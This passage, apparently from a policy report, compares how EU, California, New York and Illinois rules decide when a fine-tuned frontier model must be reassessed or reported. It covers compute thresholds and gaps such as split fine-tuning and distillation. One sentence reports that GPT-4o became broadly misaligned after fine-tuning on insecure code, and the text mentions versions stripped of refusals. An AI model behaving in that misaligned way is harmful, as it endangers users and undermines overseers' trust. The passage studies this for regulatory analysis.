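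The code is stricter than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about when to test again. Developers must update their report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks, such as further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or its "propensities", meaning how it tends to behave. OpenAI's footnote on its own fine-tuned versions makes an exception only for increased capability. Under the code, a version that had lost its refusals without gaining any capabilities could also need a new assessment. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish that assessment before offering the changed model on the market, although it can reuse earlier results that still apply.

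The code relies mostly on monitoring to cover versions that customers make. Developers can, for example, watch public forums and software repositories for signs of how people are using a model. They must normally also give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that doesn't refuse requests. These measures could reveal what fine-tuning does to a model in general, but neither involves testing each customer's version.

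The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can evaluate a model itself or seek its recall. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, so a company that relied on the one-third test could still lose in court.

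### California's "substantially modified" models

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the act covers the model because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The parent model in the EU example, at 3 × 10²⁵, would be well below the threshold.

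A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not covered. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and a company that adds 10²² operations to another developer's model has not used that much. There is some room for argument, because the computing power counted for a model includes its original training.

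A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The rule applies whether people use the model through a service or download it, since "deploy" includes making a model available for use, modification or copying.

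The legislature did not define "substantially modified", so each large developer has to describe in its framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. One company could use a rise in test scores and another the amount of extra training, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same hospital-letter model. The developer's report summarises whatever assessments it made under its own framework, so if the framework allows it to reuse the parent model's results, it can report those without running a new test.

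A developer that breaks the framework it publishes under the act can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can sue. If the framework included a promise to fine-tune closed models for testing, the Attorney General could sue the developer for breaking it. That is a good reason to want such promises in frameworks, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

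### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act as first signed also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. In March 2026 the state replaced its definition of a frontier model with one almost identical to California's. The act now covers a small model trained on a frontier model's answers only if the small model's own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

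Illinois's SB 315 also requires a report on substantially modified models without defining the term (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). But Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor, from 2028 at the earliest (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check every year whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and will assess its internal controls (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). An auditor could therefore ask why a developer decided that a fine-tuned version needed no report, but may never test that version, because the audit is about compliance.

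The table shows how the EU and California rules apply to some invented cases. In every row but the last, the parent model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the fine-tuner knows this.

| What happens | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes its own model | Same model; the developer reassesses it if the change materially undermines its case for accepting the risks | Not covered; the total is below 10²⁶ |
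| A customer fine-tunes it on a hosted service with 10²² operations | The customer is far below the line; the developer may count as the modifier | Not covered |
| A company downloads the weights and uses 10²² operations | Far below the line | Not covered |
| A company downloads the weights and uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | The company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk | Not covered; the total is 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
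| A developer fine-tunes its own parent, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Same as the first row | A report, if the developer's own criteria make the change substantial |

### Computing power as a stand-in for risk

The Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but uses this measure because it combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate. Providers' estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, and a company can work out the number before it starts training. If the test were based on dangerous capabilities instead, the hospital-letter company might have to pay for a biology evaluation just to find out whether the law applied to it.

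California chose predictability for similar reasons. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the act will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. This review replaced a proposed power for the Attorney General to change by regulation which developers the bill covered, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could pose significant catastrophic risks in future and might need another law.

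The amount of training is a poor measure of how much a fine-tune changes the risk. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a tiny amount of training by these standards. One model in Davidson's survey became much better at mathematics after fine-tuning with about 10% of the computing power used to train it originally, less than a third of what the EU test requires. Conversely, a company could exceed the threshold by training a model on an enormous amount of harmless text in a new language.

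Companies can also stay under the threshold by splitting the work. If one fine-tunes the 3 × 10²⁵ parent with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and another continues with the same amount, their combined 1.2 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold, but neither crosses it alone. Distillation is another gap, because the Commission lets a provider that distills a model leave out the computing power used to train the original.

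The one-third test arguably only determines who is responsible and was never meant to catch every dangerous version. The parent's developer is supposed to allow for smaller fine-tunes in its assessment. This works reasonably well for a closed model, which the developer still controls, but much less well after an open release. If the biology start-up that METR worried about used 10²⁴ operations to retrain the parent in the example, that would be a tenth of the EU threshold, and the start-up would have no duty as a model provider to test the new version for systemic risk.

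The Commission could still argue that the start-up had become a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model changed significantly. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing power. A start-up that read this would have good reason to think it was exempt.
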